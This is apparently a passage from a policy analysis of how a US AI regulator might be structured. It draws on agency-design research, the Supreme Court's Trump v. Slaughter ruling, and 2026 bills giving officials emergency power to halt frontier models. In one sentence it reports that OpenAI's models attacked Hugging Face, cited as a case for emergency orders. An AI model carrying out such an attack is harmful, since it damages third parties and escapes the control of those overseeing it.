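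Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence agencies, argued in *Flawed by Design* (1999) that an agency's original structure limits it for decades. In 1947 the armed services, the State Department and the FBI all wanted to keep their own intelligence work. The law that created the Central Intelligence Agency therefore gave it little power to coordinate that work, even though coordination was supposed to be its main job. A vague clause about "other functions and duties" let the agency expand into secret operations abroad instead. Congress tried again to improve coordination in 2004 by creating the Director of National Intelligence.

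Zegart thinks few voters or interest groups care how security agencies are organised, so the president and the existing departments typically settle the matter among themselves. By contrast, the agencies Carpenter studied provided services that the public noticed, such as mail delivery.

An AI regulator could expand its public work gradually, as the Post Office did, but its access to intelligence and its role in a crisis would depend on what the Pentagon and the NSA accepted when it was created. If Zegart is right, advocates should not settle for a weak agency in the hope that Congress will add emergency powers later.

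### Seven features to look for

Together with the earlier cases, this research suggests seven features that anyone can check in a bill or a budget.

| Feature | Failure it would help prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A statute that defines the agency's purpose | A cabinet secretary rewrites its mission, as Lutnick did with CAISI's | Congress may be slow to correct mistakes |
| Exclusive authority to restrict models | Officials use an export-control letter instead | Nobody else can act if the agency is slow |
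| Emergency powers of its own | It finds a danger but has to wait for another department | A president can turn the powers on a company he dislikes |
| Cleared staff and secure facilities | It has to take the NSA's word, as NIST did on encryption | Its staff may come to think as the NSA does |
| Protected funding | The White House or Congress starves it | Legislators lose some control over it |
| A duty to report to Congress | Officials silence it, as they did CAISI | Reports take time and may leak |
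| Outside evaluators | It depends on one source of expertise | Evaluators may depend on the companies they judge |

Exclusive authority and emergency powers matter most in the first days of a crisis. President Bush secretly ignored FISA's exclusivity clause. Such a clause would probably work better against an improvised ban, which a company could challenge in court, than against a secret request for a copy of a model.

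A clear statute would also help an emergency order survive in court. Rasser points out that in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs the administration had imposed under emergency powers. Anthropic's customer Legion relied on the same argument, that Congress must clearly authorise decisions of great economic importance.

Funding determines whether some of the other features work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI to test models before release but would not let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to test every frontier model on time.

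Protected funding does little to protect an agency, however, if the president controls the person who spends it. In 2010 Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve so that the bureau would not depend on yearly budget votes. In February 2025 an acting director chosen by President Trump told the bureau's staff to stop most of their work and declined its next payment from the Federal Reserve.

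Every feature that makes an agency harder to bypass also makes it more useful to a president who wants to misuse it. One protection against misuse is to require several people to agree. American banking law lets the government rescue a failed bank's customers on unusually generous terms only if two-thirds of the members of each of two boards vote for it and the Treasury secretary approves it after consulting the president. In March 2023 officials met these conditions for Silicon Valley Bank over a single weekend, so shared authority can work quickly if everyone already knows the procedure.

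### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Until 2026 Congress usually made an agency independent by limiting the president's power to fire its leaders. Members of the Federal Trade Commission, for example, served fixed terms, and the president could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had allowed this since a 1935 case, *Humphrey's Executor*.

Presidents still had much influence over such agencies, mainly because they chose new members as terms ended. Lewis cites a finding that presidents needed only about two years, on average, to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board this way. In February 2025 President Trump also signed an executive order placing independent agencies under presidential supervision. The order required them to coordinate with the White House budget office and allowed only the president or the attorney general to issue binding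 interpretations of the law. A senator who favours the change describes it in Notice & Comment, a Yale Journal on Regulation blog.

Trump also fired dozens of officials whom the law protected from dismissal without cause. One of them, FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him, and he must be able to fire them at will. In its view, an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties", for example by writing binding rules, deciding cases or suing companies.

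An AI regulator that could order a company to withdraw a model fits this description almost exactly, so Congress probably cannot protect its leaders from dismissal. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the Fed ruling narrow and says the administration lost because it had not let the Fed official argue her case. The dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule.

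The decision affects premises 4 and 5 in opposite ways. A president has less reason to bypass a regulator if he can fire its head. But he can also tell the head to pursue goals other than public safety. The head could still refuse and be fired publicly, which might embarrass the president, as the resignations threatened in 2004 would have embarrassed Bush.

*Slaughter* also makes some of Lewis's results a poor guide to the future. Congress can still write a statute and exempt an agency from budget review, but fixed terms and limits on party membership matter much less if the president can fire members early. In 2025 Trump fired both Democrats on the FTC and left their seats empty.

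Congress could instead require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote, before a commission acts. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. When Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board spent months with too few members to decide cases. If an AI regulator were unable to act in a crisis for the same reason, the president would have a good excuse to turn to the Pentagon instead.

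Separating the evaluators from the official who gives orders might be more promising. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The Government Accountability Office already works for Congress this way. AI evaluators in a similar body could report their findings to Congress, and the White House could not order them to stop. But the evaluators could not give companies orders, so another agency would probably have to require companies to give them access.

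### Bills and proposals

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December 2026. They differ in who could stop a dangerous model:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Its auditors could only recommend changes | A June draft, since split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Introduced in July and later revised |
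| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary | A discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A new Senate bill |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Nobody new, since CAISI would still test and advise | A House committee considered it in June |
| Lieu and Moran's "kill switch" bill | The Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in July |
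| Rasser's review agency | The agency itself | A published proposal |
| Amodei's outline | The government | Published in November |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the first of these, the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have put CAISI into law and authorised $100 million for it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* adds that CAISI would have licensed private auditors and developers would have paid $1 million for each violation. According to Transformer, companies would have needed an auditor but could have ignored the auditor's advice. Most Democrats opposed the draft's plan to override some state AI laws.

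The two sponsors then turned its Commerce Department provisions into the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the most carefully designed emergency power among the proposals. The commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The process would have these steps:

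1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. It expires after 45 days.
2. A final order needs a written finding. It expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
3. The company can demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
4. Congress receives a copy of every order.

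The power covers models that a company is still developing or using internally, so officials could have used it after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop the Pentagon from issuing a rival order on those grounds, but an official could still restrict a model for a different reason, such as Chinese access to the technology.

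The time limits would have done little for Anthropic in June 2026, because its models were offline for 18 days and a provisional order can last 45. The company would have gained more from the right to a hearing and a written explanation of the order. Howard Lutnick would still have made the decision. Under the original *FRONTIER Act* (2026), he would also appoint the under secretary who ran the new system.

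*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has revised the bill since July and is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new version. Stronger state laws would survive under the revised bill.

They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, whereas FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on private ones. The Institute for Security and Technology gives a practical reason to prefer government evaluators: there are only about five frontier developers to assess. SAFE would also let CAISI limit how quickly companies increase their models' abilities. Its emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. For over a year, the commerce secretary could therefore halt a model without the expert system meant to inform that decision.

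Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, giving the regulator the kind of power the FDA has over medicines.

The much more modest AI Security and Innovation Act would keep CAISI from being abolished by announcement alone and would commission a study on moving it out of NIST. Transformer reports that some legislators have discussed sending it to the Energy, State or War Departments. Moving it to the War Department (the Pentagon) would make a civilian technical body part of a security agency.

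The clearest case of emergency power in a security department is a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would let Homeland Security order a shutdown after a loss of control and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department is neither military nor mainly an intelligence service, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would write the rules. But CISA has lost many of its staff, and the Coast Guard's experience suggests that the department would give other AI harms less attention than hacking and terrorism.

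Rasser's agency would have most of the seven features, including its own emergency orders, cleared staff and several competing evaluators. He also wants unclassified findings, limits on staff moving to industry jobs, and an expiry date that would force Congress to review the agency. But his plan relies partly on fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, a protection *Slaughter* had already weakened when he published the plan.

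In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines principles for legislation that would regulate his own company, Anthropic. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they cover. Anthropic could probably afford to comply more easily than a small rival could, but the rules would also give officials more power over its training. Whether that power would be civilian depends on which department Congress gave it to.

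The existing bills have little time left to pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, and *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that many new members want strict rules. But Trump can veto their bills. He prefers light regulation and is unlikely to sign a law that limits his own choices in a crisis unless he gets something he wants in return.
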